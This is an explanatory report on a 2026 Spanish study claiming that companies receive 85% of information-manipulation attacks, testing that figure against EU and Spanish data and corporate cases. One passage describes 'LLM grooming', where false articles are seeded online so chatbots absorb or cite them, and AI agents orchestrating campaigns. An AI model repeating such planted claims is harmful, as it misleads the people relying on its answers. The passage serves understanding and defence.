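# The Across study on information manipulation against companies

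## What did the Across study report?

In November 2026 the Spanish consultancy Across released a study of information manipulation, meaning deliberate, deceptive action to change what people know or believe, whether by false content, fake accounts or hidden sources. The study is about business, whereas governments and researchers have mostly treated such campaigns as a problem for elections, wars and states. Its main finding is that critical industries, chief executives and companies now receive 85% of the attacks. It also reports early but growing use of AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

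The study is titled *Cuando el relato es un arma*, roughly "When the narrative is a weapon". Two Spanish press articles report its findings. The television newsroom Antena 3 Noticias published *El 85% de los ataques de manipulación e interferencia informativa lo sufren* (2026) online on 11 November. A week later, Morales (2026) covered the study in *Sectores estratégicos, empresas y CEO sufren el 85 % de los ataques* for PRNoticias, a trade site for the communications industry. It is unconfirmed whether Across has made the full text public, so outsiders have to rely on these two articles. They share near-identical sentences and the same long quotation from the firm's founder, so both are probably based on the same material from Across, and the second is not an independent check on the first.

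### The firm and its research centre

Across began work on 5 October 2026, the day Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez announced an early general election, according to *Ignacio Jiménez*, an interview with the firm's founder (Morales, 2026). The founder called the timing a coincidence. The firm has its head office in Madrid and a network of collaborators in 23 countries, ten in Latin America and the rest in Europe, who join projects as clients need them. It sells services in communication, strategy, data analysis, lobbying, and public and corporate affairs, with a focus on industrial and strategic sectors. The study appeared a little over five weeks after the firm opened and describes a risk to the kind of client the firm is looking for.

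The founder, Ignacio Jiménez Soler, has spent most of his career running communications for large Spanish companies. According to *Ignacio Jiménez Soler*, a profile published by the electricity company Endesa when he worked there, he was a journalist in the 1990s, partly for the newspaper ABC, and then a political communication consultant. He then spent a decade at the bank BBVA and a shorter period at the telecoms group Telefónica before joining Endesa. Morales also lists Cellnex, which runs mobile phone masts, and Enel, Endesa's Italian parent. He holds a doctorate in information sciences from the Complutense University of Madrid. He published a book on the subject, *The New Disinformation*, in 2020, before he founded the firm.

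The consultancy Across launched with two initiatives, one for research and one for training. Its research centre, The Positioning Room, covers corporate affairs, "hybrid and cognitive" activities, and the quality of information, according to Antena 3 Noticias. The terms "hybrid" and "cognitive" come from security policy. Hybrid activities combine several kinds of pressure, such as propaganda, hacking and sabotage, usually short of open war. Cognitive activities aim to influence how people perceive and judge a situation. *Cuando el relato es un arma* is the centre's first publication.

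### What counts as an attack

The Across study is mainly about a subtler kind of attack than hacking, in which the attacker alters the quality of the information people use to make decisions. Morales distinguishes this from a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, which stops a system or steals data. For example, someone who sets up a false news site to spread a rumour that a hospital is about to close has manipulated information without affecting the hospital's computers, whereas a gang that locks the hospital's files until it gets a ransom has carried out a cyberattack.

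In practice the two can go together. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, publishes a yearly report on hostile information campaigns. The March 2026 edition observed that operations increasingly combine activity in the information space with physical and cyber action (EEAS, 2026). Its glossary is also the best place to find definitions of the terms that the Across study borrows.

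The most important of these terms is FIMI, short for foreign information manipulation and interference. The EEAS defines it as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. Those responsible may be states or non-state actors, including their proxies inside or outside their own territory.

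Under that definition, an honest mistake in a newspaper is not FIMI, because nobody intended it. A campaign group's harsh but open criticism of an oil company is not FIMI either, because it involves no deception. The F stands for "foreign", so a smear that one domestic company runs against another would be information manipulation but not FIMI, at least on the ordinary reading of the word. The definition mentions political processes but not companies or markets, which reflects the term's origin in foreign and security policy. The Positioning Room has applied the term to business.

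The same glossary defines a threat actor as a government, organisation, group or individual that poses a security risk through malicious activity. The EEAS lists possible motives, including financial gain, political influence, espionage and disruption, and counts both cyberattacks and FIMI campaigns among the activities. The term therefore covers both a state intelligence service and a small firm that sells fake engagement.

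The unit of counting is the incident, an action by one or more threat actors who pursue specific objectives and intend to deceive. Analysts can rarely see intent directly, so the EEAS examines behaviour: what the actors are trying to achieve (tactics), the actions they take to achieve it (techniques), and the particular combination of those actions (procedures). That combination can indicate intent and, because it may be unique to one actor, can help analysts work out who is responsible. A common sign is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which many fake or disguised accounts are used together to mislead an audience.

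Antena 3 Noticias reports that the Across study compares companies with government institutions by their proportion of incidents. A campaign is a coherent set of incidents over a period of time, with one objective and one or more targets. The percentage of "attacks" aimed at companies depends on which of the two is counted, because a month of false stories about a single bank could count as one campaign or as a dozen incidents.

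### The method, as reported

Both articles describe the method in a single phrase. The centre analysed more than 300 information sources and specific cases in companies and industrial sectors. The Spanish wording doesn't make clear whether that number includes the cases, and "source" could mean a document, a dataset or an organisation.

The evidence that Morales relays includes observations by the AI developer Anthropic and by Microsoft, and a count of websites by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. At least part of the study therefore synthesises what other organisations had already found. This is a normal way to study a hidden activity, since the platforms and AI companies whose services the attackers use can see things that outside researchers cannot.

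### The five patterns

From this material the centre drew five conclusions, which it calls cross-cutting patterns. In the order in which Antena 3 Noticias gives them, they are:

1. Automation is an accomplished fact. Autonomous orchestration is only beginning, but it is already verifiable.
2. The economics of running an operation have changed more than its proven effectiveness.
3. The target is shifting from people to AI models themselves.
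4. Companies and individuals are now the majority target of FIMI, ahead even of government institutions as a proportion of incidents.
5. The main harm may be to the information system as a whole, through saturation and loss of legitimacy, more than through persuasion in the classic sense.

The first pattern depends on the difference between automation and autonomous orchestration. In an automated campaign, programs write the posts, translate them or publish them on a schedule, while a person still decides what the campaign does. In autonomous orchestration, an AI model decides which accounts should speak, to whom, and when. The study treats automation as established and orchestration as rare. Antena 3 Noticias reports that the study also identifies an unresolved disagreement among the main AI companies about how far threat actors have got, with Anthropic having documented one case and Microsoft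 seeing no large-scale use.

The economic point is that material has become cheap to produce in large quantities, which doesn't show that it works. As an example of industrial-scale output, Morales cites 3.6 million articles a year from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The claim covers only what researchers have demonstrated, so the material may have effects that nobody has yet measured.

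The shift towards AI models makes sense because people now ask chatbots many of the questions they once asked search engines. An operator can fill the web with false articles in the hope that the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots will absorb them in training or cite them when someone asks about the subject. Researchers call this LLM grooming. The final audience is still people, who may be less wary of a claim in a chatbot's answer than of the same claim on an unknown website.

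The claim about companies and individuals is the closest to the headline figure, though the wording differs slightly. The 85% covers critical industries, chief executives and companies. "Individuals" is a wider category than chief executives and could include politicians, journalists or activists. The wording of the headline also implies a trend, as both articles say that these targets "already" receive 85% of the attacks and that manipulation no longer affects only states. It is unclear how well the figure agrees with other counts.

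The centre is more cautious about harm, which it describes with the word "may". Saturation differs from classic persuasion, in which someone reads a false claim and comes to believe it. If false and low-quality material becomes common enough, readers have to spend more effort to find anything reliable, and some of them stop trusting accurate sources as well. On this view, an operation could do damage even if nobody believed any particular story in it.

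### Why bad information would hurt a company

In a statement that both articles quote, Jiménez Soler says that the worse the information a company uses to make decisions, the worse its strategic results will be, or the worse its image among stakeholders. A month earlier, he had told Morales that corporate advice now needs a more analytical approach, beginning with a better diagnosis of the client's situation.

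The statement covers two ways that information manipulation can harm a company. The first is by misleading its managers. For example, fake accounts might simulate local anger about a planned power line. Executives who mistake it for real opinion may move or drop the line, and the attacker would have succeeded without changing any resident's mind. The second is by misleading people outside management, such as investors, customers, regulators and staff. This can hurt the company even if its managers know the truth. The remedies would differ, since a company can check what its executives read far more easily than what everyone else reads.

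Jiménez Soler considers all this especially relevant to listed companies and to those in industrial sectors critical to a country. He does not explain why, but a listed company's share price depends on what investors believe about it from one minute to the next, so a false story can move the price before anyone corrects it. In electricity or telecoms, where he worked, the consequences of a bad decision or a collapse of public trust reach well beyond the company's owners.

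That reasoning concerns how much damage an attack could do, and it would hold even if such attacks were rare. Jiménez Soler also claims that attempts to interfere with or manipulate information are increasing among companies in strategic sectors. This second claim is about frequency, so it needs different evidence.

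## Is it true that 85% of attacks target companies?

The 85% figure is probably wrong if "attacks" means all information manipulation. The two public counts that come closest to testing the claim give much lower shares. In one, companies make up 4% of the organisations targeted. In the other, they make up between 48% and 60% of the names in a set of Spanish fact-checks. Neither press report explains how Across reached its figure, and a study that looks for cases inside companies will mostly find attacks on companies. However, the public counts may well understate companies' share, because businesses keep many attacks to themselves and the public bodies that count attacks mostly watch governments and elections.

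### What the percentage measures

The study reportedly draws on more than 300 sources and cases, but the number of sources can differ from the number of attacks. The EEAS report of March 2026 is one source that covers 540 incidents, while twenty newspaper articles about the same fake press release would be twenty sources for one incident. If The Positioning Room sorted its material by subject and about 255 of 300 items dealt with business, the 85% is the share of its material that was about business. If it counted attacks, it should have a total, but neither Antena 3 Noticias nor Morales gives one. Their articles also don't state the period studied, the countries covered or how the target of each attack was determined.

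The centre may have taken the 85% figure from someone else's data, as it did with NewsGuard's count of websites. No known earlier dataset puts the share of attacks on companies at 85%, though one could exist in a private or paid-for report.

The categories are also a problem. The headline groups critical industries, chief executives and companies, but these overlap. An electricity supplier, for example, is both a critical industry and a company. The group may also include targets that aren't businesses. Public hospitals and state railways are critical to a country, so a smear against one could count as an attack on industry or on the state. The study's fourth pattern calls the group "companies and individuals", which includes politicians.

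Even with fixed categories, someone has to decide who the target of each story is. According to ENISA (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, a pro-Russian operation known as Matryoshka blamed the European power cut of April 2025 on EU sanctions against Russia. ENISA's analysts counted this as an attack on the EU, but an analyst working for the electricity industry could reasonably file the same story under critical industries.

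Attacks on well-known companies raise the same difficulty. In *Foreign Malign Influence Targeting U.S. and Allied Corporations*, a brief for the Washington think tank CSIS, Byman (2025) argues that Russia often attacks American companies to serve another aim. He cites a conference Russia held in Africa in 2023, which included claims that US drug companies were running biological tests under cover of vaccination. One coder would record the drug companies as the target, and another the United States. In a dataset with many such cases, the coding rule alone could change the share of attacks that target companies by tens of percentage points.

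### The EU's count of targets

The EEAS probably has the fullest public data on the targets of foreign campaigns. Its analysts combine their own monitoring with open-source research, and keep activity that public reporting or independent analysis links to FIMI. They record each incident in STIX, a standard format for sharing threat intelligence, with separate entries for parts such as the pieces of content and the techniques involved. For 2025 they logged 540 incidents, about 43,000 pieces of content and 10,500 websites and social media channels. That is roughly 80 pieces of content per incident, so counting pieces of content instead of incidents could give very different percentages.

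In those incidents, the analysts identified around 200 different organisations and nearly 140 individuals as targets. About eight of the organisations (4%) were private companies. Political figures, including Volodymyr Zelensky, Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, made up 66% of the individuals. Business people were one of seven smaller groups, the largest of which made up 10%, so there were at most about 14 of them. Together, companies and business people were at most about 22 of the roughly 340 targets, or 6 to 7%.

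These are shares of distinct targets, whereas the study's fourth pattern refers to a proportion of incidents. An organisation that attackers hit fifty times appears only once in a list of distinct targets, so a handful of companies could in principle account for most of the incidents. But to account for 85% of the 540 incidents, or 459, the eight companies would have had to appear in about 57 each. Ukraine, the country that attackers targeted most, appeared in 112.

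A looser definition of "company" would not bring the EEAS figure up to 85% either. The EEAS lists traditional media separately from private companies, although many newspapers are private businesses. But no category in its chart of organisations exceeds 36%, so counting even the largest as business would bring the total only to 40%.

The study's wording about "companies and individuals" fits these data much better than its headline does. The eight or so companies and all the individuals together make up about 148 of the 340 named targets, or 44%, while the largest single category of organisation has about 72. But some 92 of those 148 are political figures, so the study's wording can be correct and still give a chief executive almost no information about the risk to the firm.

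The EEAS warns that its findings, which include the 4% figure, "do not claim to be exhaustive or representative". They do not cover all regions or languages. About 88% of the content it recorded was on X, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from most of its rivals. Elections were a main focus of the Russian activity it found, and specific events, especially breaking news and votes, triggered nearly half of all incidents.

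The sample also covers a narrow range of attackers. The EU's analysts attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. They left the other 65% unattributed but found signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. Such a dataset excludes purely domestic smears and frauds. The 4% is therefore decent evidence about which organisations Russian and Chinese operations target in the places the EU monitors, but it is of little use for judging how often companies face other kinds of attack.

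The share of attacks that target companies can depend entirely on which cases a study includes. ENISA and the EEAS jointly reported 86 FIMI operations between mid-2024 and mid-2025, but they included only those aimed at EU bodies or the public institutions of member states, so the share for private companies is zero by definition. This doesn't mean that companies are safe, and the same caution applies to a study whose cases come from companies.

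### A Spanish count that includes business

A University of Cádiz study provides a count from a setting much closer to Across's own. *Desinformación sobre empresas e instituciones y sus estrategias de respuesta* (Rodríguez-Fernández, Robles Márquez and Rodríguez de Austria Giménez de Aragón, 2026) draws on 630 articles in which four Spanish fact-checking organisations examined a false claim. The sample covers all of 2023 and, to look for changes over time, the second quarters of 2024 and 2025. One researcher collected the data and another checked the entries.

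Companies were the largest group in every period. The 2023 fact-checks named 156 companies, 83 institutions and 87 public figures, so companies made up 48% of the 326 names. In the second quarter of 2025, they were 50 of the 83 names, or 60%. The figures for the 2024 quarter are less reliable, because the published total of 140 names exceeds the total of 127 mentions, and every name needs at least one mention. The breakdown of 38 companies, 25 institutions and 14 public figures suggests that companies made up about 49% that quarter.

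This supports the idea that false content involves business more often than the debate about elections would suggest. It supports the Across figure less strongly than it appears to, because the researchers excluded political parties and false stories meant mainly to damage a politician's reputation. At three of the four fact-checkers, they searched under labels such as "scam", "phishing" and "cybercrime". These choices make sense for a study of corporate communication, but they remove most of the cases in which a politician would be the victim. *Managing corporate communication amid the rise of disinformation industry* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026), a short English account of the same research, calls companies the primary targets of disinformation without mentioning those exclusions. A reader who saw only that account could easily think the finding covers all disinformation.

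Much of the content was also fraud that used a company's name. Typically, a criminal sends a message that appears to come from a supermarket, and the customer loses money. The supermarket is harmed too, and could count as the target under a broad definition of information manipulation. But few such scams would count as FIMI, and the study's fourth pattern refers explicitly to FIMI.

The result also depends on what counts as one attack. Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues found that in 2025 one piece of false content could involve five or six brands from the same sector. The fraudsters offered fake giveaways in the names of firms such as Primor, Pandora and Decathlon, using a single server that changed the logo and colours depending on the link. This can be counted as one scam or, if each brand is counted separately, as five or six attacks on companies.

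The names of public bodies recurred more often. The three most frequent names across the 630 fact-checks were the tax agency, the postal service Correos and the traffic authority. Correos is state-owned, but the researchers counted it as a company.

The share in the Spanish data also depends on who counts as "individuals". Adding public figures to the companies raises it from 48% to 75% for 2023, and from 60% to 73% for 2025. These figures include business leaders such as Elon Musk and the chairman of the oil company Repsol, but also the king of Spain and the president of the Madrid region, whose images fraudsters used to sell fake investments. A sample that leans towards scams and a loose definition of "individuals" can together produce a share within about ten points of 85%. It is unknown whether Across used a similar sample or definition.

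Little evidence supports the founder's claim that attacks on companies are increasing. The share for companies rose between 2023 and 2025 in the Cádiz data, but the number of fact-checks fell from 130 in the second quarter of 2023 to 86 two years later. The researchers think the fact-checkers' priorities may explain the fall. Byman quotes Rafi Mendelsohn of Cyabra, who describes a "massive increase" in the use of election-style methods against companies. Cyabra sells tools for detecting fake accounts, so it sees a lot of this activity and also profits from concern about it.

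### How much selection would it take?

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when some kinds of case are likelier than others to enter a sample. Its size is easy to work out in this case. Suppose that companies receive a true share p of all attacks, and that a study's sample shows a share s. Let r be the number of times likelier an attack on a company is to enter the sample than an attack on anyone else. The odds in the sample, s / (1 − s), are then the true odds, p / (1 − p), multiplied by r. Rearranged, this gives:

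r = [s / (1 − s)] / [p / (1 − p)]

For a sample share of 85% the top half is 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. The rest depends on the true share.

| True share of attacks on companies (p) | Over-sampling needed for a sample to show 85% (r) |
|---|---|
| 4% | 136 |
| 20% | 23 |
| 50% | 5.7 |
| 60% | 3.8 |

The first row would apply, for example, if 40 of 1,000 attacks hit companies and a researcher found all 40 but only seven of the other 960. Companies would then make up 85% of the 47 attacks in the sample.

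Even a factor of 136 need not involve any dishonesty. Someone who reads the business press, talks to corporate security departments and searches for cases in the energy sector will find almost nothing about false stories in the Moldovan election. If the researcher accepts only business cases, r has no upper limit. The lower rows require smaller factors. If half of all attacks really hit companies, a researcher with good corporate contacts could easily be six times more likely to hear about those than about other attacks.

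The table is an illustration, because nobody knows p. The 4% comes from the EEAS chart of organisations and does not measure the share of all incidents, so 136 is not an estimate of Across's error.

The same arithmetic applies to the official data. If companies receive 85% of attacks and a public body's sample shows 4%, then that body must be 136 times likelier to record an attack on another target than one on a company. Both samples could also be skewed, in opposite directions. If each were off by a factor of about 12, the true share would be roughly a third. There is no evidence that the two distortions are equal, but a share well between 4% and 85% is more plausible than either figure.

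### Attacks that nobody reports

Official counts almost certainly miss some attacks on companies. Byman interviewed security staff at a range of US companies, off the record, and concluded that his sources greatly underestimate the amount of disinformation against business. Many interviewees said their companies struggled to track it. Firms often do not know who really owns the accounts that criticise them, and an attack with no known foreign link cannot be included in a count of foreign interference. Byman adds that US agencies and social media companies pay far less attention to false stories about companies than to those about governments or society.

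A company that does identify the attacker may still prefer to stay silent. Byman notes that firms can have business reasons not to alienate even a hostile government. A listed company also has to consider that a public complaint may spread the rumour further. Other companies never look for the attacker. Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of 3,100 communication professionals in 48 countries, in which 22.5% of organisations had suffered from disinformation during the month of the study but only 12% had advanced routines for identifying it. The survey is old, and practice has probably improved since.

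China may account for much of what is missing from the EU's figures. In China Observers' *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge*, the analyst Konrad Szatters argues that these figures possibly underestimate Beijing's operations because most of the infrastructure is covert. Byman finds that Chinese campaigns against companies often have commercial aims, while Russian ones mostly serve strategic ends. He puts the number of companies Beijing has targeted at more than 100. He gives no period for that number, so it is not directly comparable with the eight or so companies in the EU's 2025 data, but the gap is large.

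The EEAS also describes a Chinese practice it calls transnational information suppression, which uses threats and incentives to push media, businesses and others into censoring themselves. It admits that this practice is often overlooked and difficult to track. When the pressure works on a company, the company keeps quiet, so analysts have no false post to log.

None of these sources estimates how many attacks go unrecorded. Together, they make it likely that the true share of attacks targeting companies is well above 4%, and 85% remains possible. Supporting the 85% figure would take evidence about the unrecorded attacks, which Across might have. After a career in large companies, Jiménez Soler may well know of attacks that no public body ever recorded.

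Surveys of companies cannot fill the gap, although people often quote them as if they could. Byman cites the communications firm Kekst CNC, which reported that 95% of the companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, had suffered from "noncredible reporting". That is the share of companies that were attacked, whereas the Across figure is supposed to be the share of all attacks that target companies. If 95 of the 100 companies each suffered one false story in a year and governments suffered 1,000, 95% of the companies would be victims, but they would receive less than 9% of the attacks.

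### Who benefits from the number

Across sells advice to the kind of company that its study presents as the main target, so the finding is good for its sales. This is a reason to ask for the data, but it doesn't make the number wrong. A firm that had honestly found a serious threat to its clients would also want to publicise it.

Much of the other evidence also comes from interested parties. Kekst CNC sells strategic communication. Public bodies are not neutral either. The EEAS uses its report to argue for a larger operational role against foreign campaigns, and state-backed attacks on elections support that argument better than a false rumour about a supermarket would. The important difference is how much outsiders can check. The EEAS publishes its definitions and total number of incidents, along with a warning about its sample. Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues went further and put their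 database and classification files in Zenodo, a public research archive, so readers can find the inconsistency in their 2024 totals and look for its cause.

For anyone to check the 85%, Across would have to publish:

- the number of attacks in the sample, the number that it assigned to each type of target, and whether it counted incidents, campaigns or something else;
- the period and the countries that the sample covers;
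- the list of sources, and how the centre searched for cases, including whether it looked for attacks on governments as hard as for attacks on companies;
- its rule for choosing the target when a story involves both a company and a state, and its treatment of state-owned firms, politicians and scams that use a brand;
- the earlier figure behind the word "already", if there is one;
- the original dataset, if the percentage comes from another organisation.

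The centre could publish most of this without breaching confidentiality by removing company names and still giving the date, country, sector and type of each attack. Even the number of attacks would help a great deal, because 17 out of 20 and 255 out of 300 both come to 85%. If the centre had drawn only 20 attacks at random from all those that took place, the true share could be anywhere between about 64% and 95%.

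## What does an information attack on a company look like?

In a typical attack, someone with a motive makes a false or distorted claim, attaches it to a source that looks credible, and spreads it until investors, journalists, customers or officials act on it. Many attempts fail before anyone acts. The manipulation is well documented in campaigns against the mining company Lynas, the construction group Vinci, the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel and the French Rafale fighter jet. Vinci's is the only case in which the evidence clearly shows that false information caused a financial loss.

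### The usual course of an attack

A failed fraud in London shows the stages unusually well, because the man behind it pleaded guilty. Christopher Woolcott had bought almost £70,000 of shares in Touchstone Exploration, a Calgary oil and gas company listed in Toronto and London. He was in debt and hoped to recover his losses on the shares, according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026). He invented a takeover offer worth about twice the company's market value, which could have doubled the price of his shares if other investors had believed it.

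He then needed a credible source, so he posed as a representative of a private equity firm and forged a letter from the bank HSBC that showed £217 million in an account. He also forged a letter from an invented solicitor at a real law firm. He told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, that he had used ChatGPT for document templates and guidance. He copied logos from Google, improvised the signatures and posted the letters from a stationery shop.

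The next stages are amplification, which makes a claim look widespread or important, and pick-up by trusted people. Woolcott joined an online discussion group for Touchstone investors, where he planned to leak the offer. He also met the chief executive, Paul Baay, at a London hotel under another false name and pressed him to announce the offer publicly. An announcement would have helped Woolcott more than any number of fake accounts, because investors expect a listed company to tell the truth about a bid. But Baay thought the offer "too good to be true", and the attack stalled. The FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences* confirms that Woolcott stood to gain only if the market heard of the bid.

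In the last stage, an attack affects something the company cares about, such as its share price, sales, permits or decisions. Not every attack goes through all the stages. A hoaxer who fools a news agency needs no fake accounts, and activists can begin with a real grievance and add fake accounts later.

### Who attacks companies, and why

Attackers differ mainly in what they want. The last column of the table shows which of them the EEAS definition of FIMI would cover.

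| Attacker | Usual aim | Does it count as FIMI? |
|---|---|---|
| State or its proxies | Strategic or commercial advantage for the country | Usually, if the state is foreign |
| Competitor | Customers or contracts | Only if it is foreign and the harm extends to public procedures or politics |
| Market manipulator | Profit from a change in the share price | Rarely |
| Activist | A change in the company's policy or leadership | Not if the campaign is open or domestic; a covert foreign network could qualify |
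| Fraudster | Money or passwords | Rarely |

A market manipulator can profit whether a share price rises or falls. Woolcott owned shares, so he needed the price to rise. Someone who wants it to fall can sell short, by borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back more cheaply after the false news has spread.

The types also overlap. A state may attack a foreign manufacturer to help its own manufacturers, which makes it much like a competitor. Outsiders often cannot tell who is responsible for an attack, and therefore whether it is FIMI. For example, a false story about pollution from a mine could come from a foreign government, a rival miner or an angry neighbour.

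Each case also involves three separate claims: that manipulation took place, that it reached many people, and that it caused the loss. Evidence for the first does not prove the other two, though people often treat it as if it did. A network of thousands of fake accounts may have almost no readers, and a false story that millions read may not change what any of them buys.

### Lynas and the plant in Texas

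Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China dominates the market for them. The Australian company Lynas is one of the few large producers outside China. In 2022 it held a $120 million contract to build a processing plant in Texas for the US Department of Defense, according to Defense One's *China's Disinformation Warriors May Be Coming for Your Company* (2022).

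In June of that year the security firm Mandiant reported that a pro-China network it calls Dragonbridge, which it had followed since 2019, had targeted the plant. The network consisted of thousands of fake accounts across many platforms, according to the excerpt of the report HSToday republished. The operators made some accounts seem to belong to people in Texas and used them to warn of environmental damage from the plant, CyberScoop reported. They wrote mostly in English, with some posts in Chinese and a few in Malay. That month they also targeted two other companies with rare-earth plans, Appia in Canada and USA Rare Earth.

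Much of the material was distorted rather than invented. The risk consultancy RANE (2022) noted that the operators reposted real statements by American politicians who opposed the plant. The operators also joined a real environmental group on Facebook, where they claimed that the companies and the US government were exposing local people to radioactive contamination.

The accounts are known to have been fake, but who ran them is less certain. Mandiant linked the activity to Dragonbridge and to China's political interests, but lacked the data to name a specific actor, according to a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal, *China Digital Campaign Used Social Media to Target Mining Firms* (2022). John Hultquist, Mandiant's vice president of intelligence, thought such an operation needed a well-funded and well-staffed organisation.

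The campaign seems to have had little effect. The operators called for protests in Texas, and when nobody protested, they posted photographs of old demonstrations in Malaysia as if the call had worked. Most of the accounts were gone by the time of the Reuters story, and RANE judged the impact negligible. These assessments came within days of Mandiant's report, too early to detect a slow effect on, say, local support for a permit, but no one has produced evidence of a loss.

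Lynas and Appia told Reuters they had learned of the campaign from Mandiant. Appia's chief executive said his company had tried to investigate and "couldn't figure out anything". This suggests the posts were doing little visible harm.

Information operations "rarely target the private sector so directly and aggressively", Hultquist said in Security Solutions Media's *Mandiant uncovers Chinese-backed cyber campaign against Aussie rare earths miner*. He meant the kind of operation that Mandiant tracks, not scams that use a brand. If he was right, a share of 85% for companies in 2026 would be a very large shift in four years.

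### The Vinci hoax

On 22 November 2016 at 16:05, several newsrooms received a press release that appeared to come from Vinci, a large French construction group. It falsely stated that Vinci had discovered serious accounting irregularities, would report a loss instead of profits for 2015 and the first half of 2016, and had dismissed its finance director. The hoaxers had copied the company's website, created e-mail addresses containing its name, and used the names of its real communications director and head of press. They had not broken into Vinci's computers, according to the company's own account (VINCI, 2016).

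The news agencies Bloomberg and Dow Jones sent out parts of the release within two minutes. At Bloomberg, two journalists handled it on a desk that turns company announcements into instant headlines. They published their first alert about a minute after the release arrived, without checking anything, according to the AMF, the French financial markets regulator, which later fined Bloomberg.

Vinci's spokesman began to deny the story at 16:10, and the agencies repeated the denial at once, but the shares kept falling. At 16:15 the exchange suspended trading, with the shares down by more than 18%. When trading resumed four minutes later, the price returned to nearly its earlier level.

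At 16:27 the hoaxers sent a second false release that contained a partial denial, so journalists had to tell the real denial from a fake one. Vinci did not post its own written denial on its website until 16:49. A third message, at 17:35, contained an anonymous claim of responsibility that Vinci considered false.

The evidence supports all three claims well in this case. Vinci, the regulator and Bloomberg agree that the release was a hoax. It reached the whole market, although the hoaxers had to deceive only a handful of journalists. The price fell within minutes of the alerts and recovered once the denial had spread, which is hard to explain except by the false news.

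The hoax's lasting damage is less clear. According to a separate AMF statement, the shares still closed more than 4% down that day, though some of that fall may have had other causes. The company's value mostly recovered, but investors who sold near the bottom lost money permanently, and those who bought from them gained. No one has publicly established who was behind the hoax. When the regulator announced its fine in 2019, a Bloomberg spokesman complained to Reuters that the regulator had failed to find the perpetrator. The hoax could have been market manipulation, activism or something else, and no public evidence justifies counting it as FIMI.

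### How to estimate the effect on a share price

Share prices move every day for many reasons, so the raw fall after an attack can badly misstate the damage. Economists use a method called an event study, which compares what the share did with what it would probably have done anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The part in brackets is the expected return. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return on days when the market is flat. Analysts estimate both from trading days before the event.

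In an invented example, a company worth €2 billion suffers an attack, and its shares fall by 6% on a day when the market falls by 1.5%. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the expected return is 1.2 × −1.5% = −1.8%, and the abnormal return is −6% − (−1.8%) = −4.2%. This is equivalent to a loss of €84 million, compared with €120 million for the full 6% fall.

The analyst also has to check whether −4.2% is unusual for this share. If the daily movement that the market doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 2%, an abnormal return this large would occur by chance on about one day in 28. Over three days the standard deviation grows to about 3.5% (2% × √3), and a total abnormal return of −4.2% would be unremarkable. Short windows therefore give clearer evidence, and Vinci's ten-minute window gives about the clearest available, because the whole market rarely moves much in so short a time. Adjusting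 for market movements matters much more for the 4% fall at the close.

Even a perfect event study measures the combined effect of everything unexpected that happened to the company in the window. If real and fake criticism arrive together, the study cannot separate their effects.

### Cracker Barrel's logo

In August 2025, the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel removed the old man leaning on a barrel from its logo. Critics on X attacked the new design as "woke" and called for a boycott. A week later the company restored the old logo.

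Two firms that sell tools for monitoring online conversation reported that fake accounts had made the backlash look bigger. PeakMetrics flagged 44.5% of a sample of 52,000 posts from the first 24 hours as likely automated, and 24% of the more than two million posts from 19 August to 5 September. According to Cyabra's *How Fake Profiles Amplified Cracker Barrel’s $100M Logo Crisis*, 21% of the profiles in the conversation were fake.

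These numbers can all be right, because they measure different things. PeakMetrics counted posts, and the share fell as more people joined in. Cyabra counted profiles. If 21 of 100 profiles are fake and post three times each, while the other 79 post once, the fake profiles write 63 of the 142 posts, or 44%. PeakMetrics did find accounts that repeated the same boycott message 10 to 20 times.

All the figures could also be too high. Neither firm's published summary gives an error rate, and a detector that wrongly flags 15% of real posts will report 15% automation in a conversation with no bots. PeakMetrics treats identical wording in 70% of the boycott posts as a sign of automation, but real people copy slogans too. Still, two firms with different methods found substantial fake activity, so some manipulation probably took place.

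Its reach is harder to judge. Cyabra reports that people could have seen the fake profiles' posts 4.45 million times. Real profiles engaged with the posts 3,268 times, or about seven times per 10,000 potential views. PeakMetrics concluded that the discontent began with activist and meme accounts run by people, not with bots. It found no evidence of foreign state involvement, so the case doesn't look like FIMI.

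The share price fell 10.5% between 20 and 22 August, as fake activity peaked. Cyabra calls this "concrete evidence" of financial damage from digital manipulation, but the shared timing is much weaker evidence than that. The figure appears without any adjustment for the market. Real anger peaked on the same days, and investors could also have disliked the redesign itself.

The company had other problems too. Its chief executive had told investors in 2024 that customer traffic was 16% lower than in 2019, according to Fortune (2025). An activist investor, Sardar Biglari, was openly attacking the board, and a post by Donald Trump Jr. had escalated the uproar, according to a September article in Fortune (2025). On 26 August the shares rose by as much as 6.3% after President Trump called for the old logo, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Cracker Barrel Should Restore Old Logo After Backlash*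 (2025). The company dropped the new logo the same day, and the shares rose by up to 7.4% before the market opened the next morning, according to Bloomberg's *Cracker Barrel Scraps New Logo After Social Media Backlash* (2025). Investors evidently cared about the dispute, but these price movements don't show that bots were the reason.

Cracker Barrel's business also suffered after the logo had gone. In the three months to 31 October, revenue fell by 5.7% and sales at comparable restaurants by 4.7%, according to a December article in Fortune (2025). For sales to fall, real customers must have stayed away. Some may have done so because fake accounts had angered them, but nobody has measured how many.

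### The Rafale after the India-Pakistan conflict

The Rafale is a fighter aircraft made by the French company Dassault Aviation. India used it in a four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, and Pakistan said it had shot down three of them. A Chinese-made J-10 did shoot down at least one, according to a Reuters story in Arab News, *China ran campaign to discredit French Rafale fighter after India-Pakistan conflict*. It was the first known loss of a Rafale in combat, the Associated Press reported in the Inquirer. The campaign to discredit the Rafale therefore exaggerated a real loss.

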